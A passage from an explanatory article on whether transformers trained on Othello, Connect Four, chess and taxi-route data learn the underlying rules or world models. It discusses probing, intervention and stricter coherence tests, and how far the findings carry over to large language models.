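Researchers can also check exactly whether a move in a board game is legal, and a network can learn legality from examples without being given the rules. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to keep track of the colours to tell which moves are legal.

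Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares, with no information about the board or the colours of the discs. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

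They then used probes to test whether the network represents the board internally. A probe is a small separate program trained to read some fact, here the contents of each square, from the network's internal numbers. The best probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for a probe on the same layer of an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. So Li and colleagues altered the internal numbers until the probe's output for one disc changed to the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked equally well for boards that can't arise in a legal game, where familiar positions would be no help.

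According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later researchers generally describe a two-step process that resembles rule following, in which the network updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves. A 2024 analysis of the network's internals, posted on LessWrong, concluded that it had learned a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules that each cover a few squares in certain circumstances. The two descriptions are compatible, since a network could assemble an accurate board from hundreds of these heuristics. The network's behavior in unusual games would distinguish them, because the heuristics might not produce an accurate board there.

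### Testing for more than legal moves

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model has learned a game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

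They propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If the sequences lead to different boards, the network should pick out continuations that are legal after one but not the other (distinction). They also replace some of the network's moves with other legal ones and check whether it can still finish the game legally. The table compares two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained, one on championship games and the other on random games.

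| Training games | Compression | Distinction: continuations found | Legal games, no moves replaced | Legal games, 10% of moves replaced at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Championship | 0% | 27% | 100% | 5% |
| Random | 98% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on championship games seems to rely on familiar play. The network trained on random games comes close to the true rules on every measure, which is hard to explain if it has only a loose collection of shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues note that networks seem to learn more of the structure from random games, but their random set was more than a hundred times larger than the championship set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of game.

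The same study trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the transformers' routes contained impossible streets. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns made by a transformer trained on shortest routes with the legal turn it ranked lowest, its rate of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%.

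A second study by some of the same researchers, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a network reuses what it has learned. The researchers gave networks trained on Othello small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that had organised its knowledge around boards should usually give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board. On the study's scale, where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a network with no Othello training.

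In the 2025 test, a network trained to write out the board often got squares wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal. It recovered little more of the board than it needed to identify the legal moves. This is hardly a fault in a network trained only to predict the next move, though two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later. The finding doesn't contradict the earlier success with random games, because the 2024 tests measure how a network plays, while the 2025 test measures what it carries over to other tasks.

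### Chess against an opponent that wants illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers on chess games and searched directly for failures. Those with the most training data predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. A program then played White against each network, choosing only legal moves, to raise the probability of an illegal reply.

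Every network eventually made illegal moves. The program induced them in 97% or more of the games against networks trained on random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in only about 39%, but this lower rate depended on familiar openings. When the games started with 60 random legal moves, the rate rose to 86%. This rise is what we would expect from pattern matching, because the rules of chess are the same in unfamiliar positions.

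These results also weaken the idea that random games teach rules better than expert games do. After ordinary next-move training on 500,000 games, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 95% of its games against a random opponent, compared with 82% for the network trained on expert games. The two tests weren't identical, because each network started from openings in its own training data.

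Many of the networks suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board. But the networks follow the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate set of numbers for each position in the text. Training never adjusts the numbers for positions beyond that length, so a network could fail there even if it had otherwise learned the rules perfectly.

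In one attack on the network trained on human games, about 81% of its illegal moves were also illegal on the board that a probe decoded from the same network. The network contained the information needed to reject these moves but still produced them, much as a model can state a rule and then break it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little causal effect on the moves. That seems to conflict with the Othello experiments, but Li and colleagues altered the network from its middle layers onward, while the chess probes read only the last layer. A network might use its board representation in earlier layers and have only an unused copy in the last.

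### How far this carries over to large models

Depth limits probably explain few of the failures in the brick and puzzle tests. In a valid construction of three bricks, no brick is more than two links from another, a distance that one layer can handle in Ye and colleagues' simplified network. A 10 × 10 Bridges board has fewer than 128 islands, which is within the limit for 32 layers in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. If the 3ᴸ rule held for a 32-layer language model, the model could handle graphs with a diameter of up to nearly two quadrillion. Reasoning models can also write out intermediate steps, an option that Ye and colleagues deliberately excluded.

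The effect of training data is more likely to carry over to large language models, since it doesn't depend on a network being small. If a model is trained mostly on objects in which every piece with a neighbour belongs to the same connected whole, there is little pressure to learn to trace links. But nobody outside the developers knows how many long chains or separate components a commercial model's training data contains. Ye and colleagues' networks also received a ready-made table of links and could use the whole table at every layer, whereas a language model has to extract the links from text, which it processes from left to right.

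Some direct evidence comes from large models, though it is old. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading models were almost perfect at connectivity on small graphs. In Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle with three people. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it judged further statements consistently for only 21% of such pairs.

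That figure may not indicate incoherence, because the test is strict. Each pair of clue sets came with five statements, and disagreement on any one of them counted as failure. A judge that applied the rules but erred at random on 16% of its verdicts would also score about 21%.

Unlike a prompted model, the game-playing networks never receive a rule, only examples of legal play, so their failures show how hard it is to recover a rule from examples. If the rules of Othello changed, Othello-GPT would have to be trained on new games. A language model can be given the new rule in its prompt, and in the football test, reasoning models applied such a rule correctly every time.
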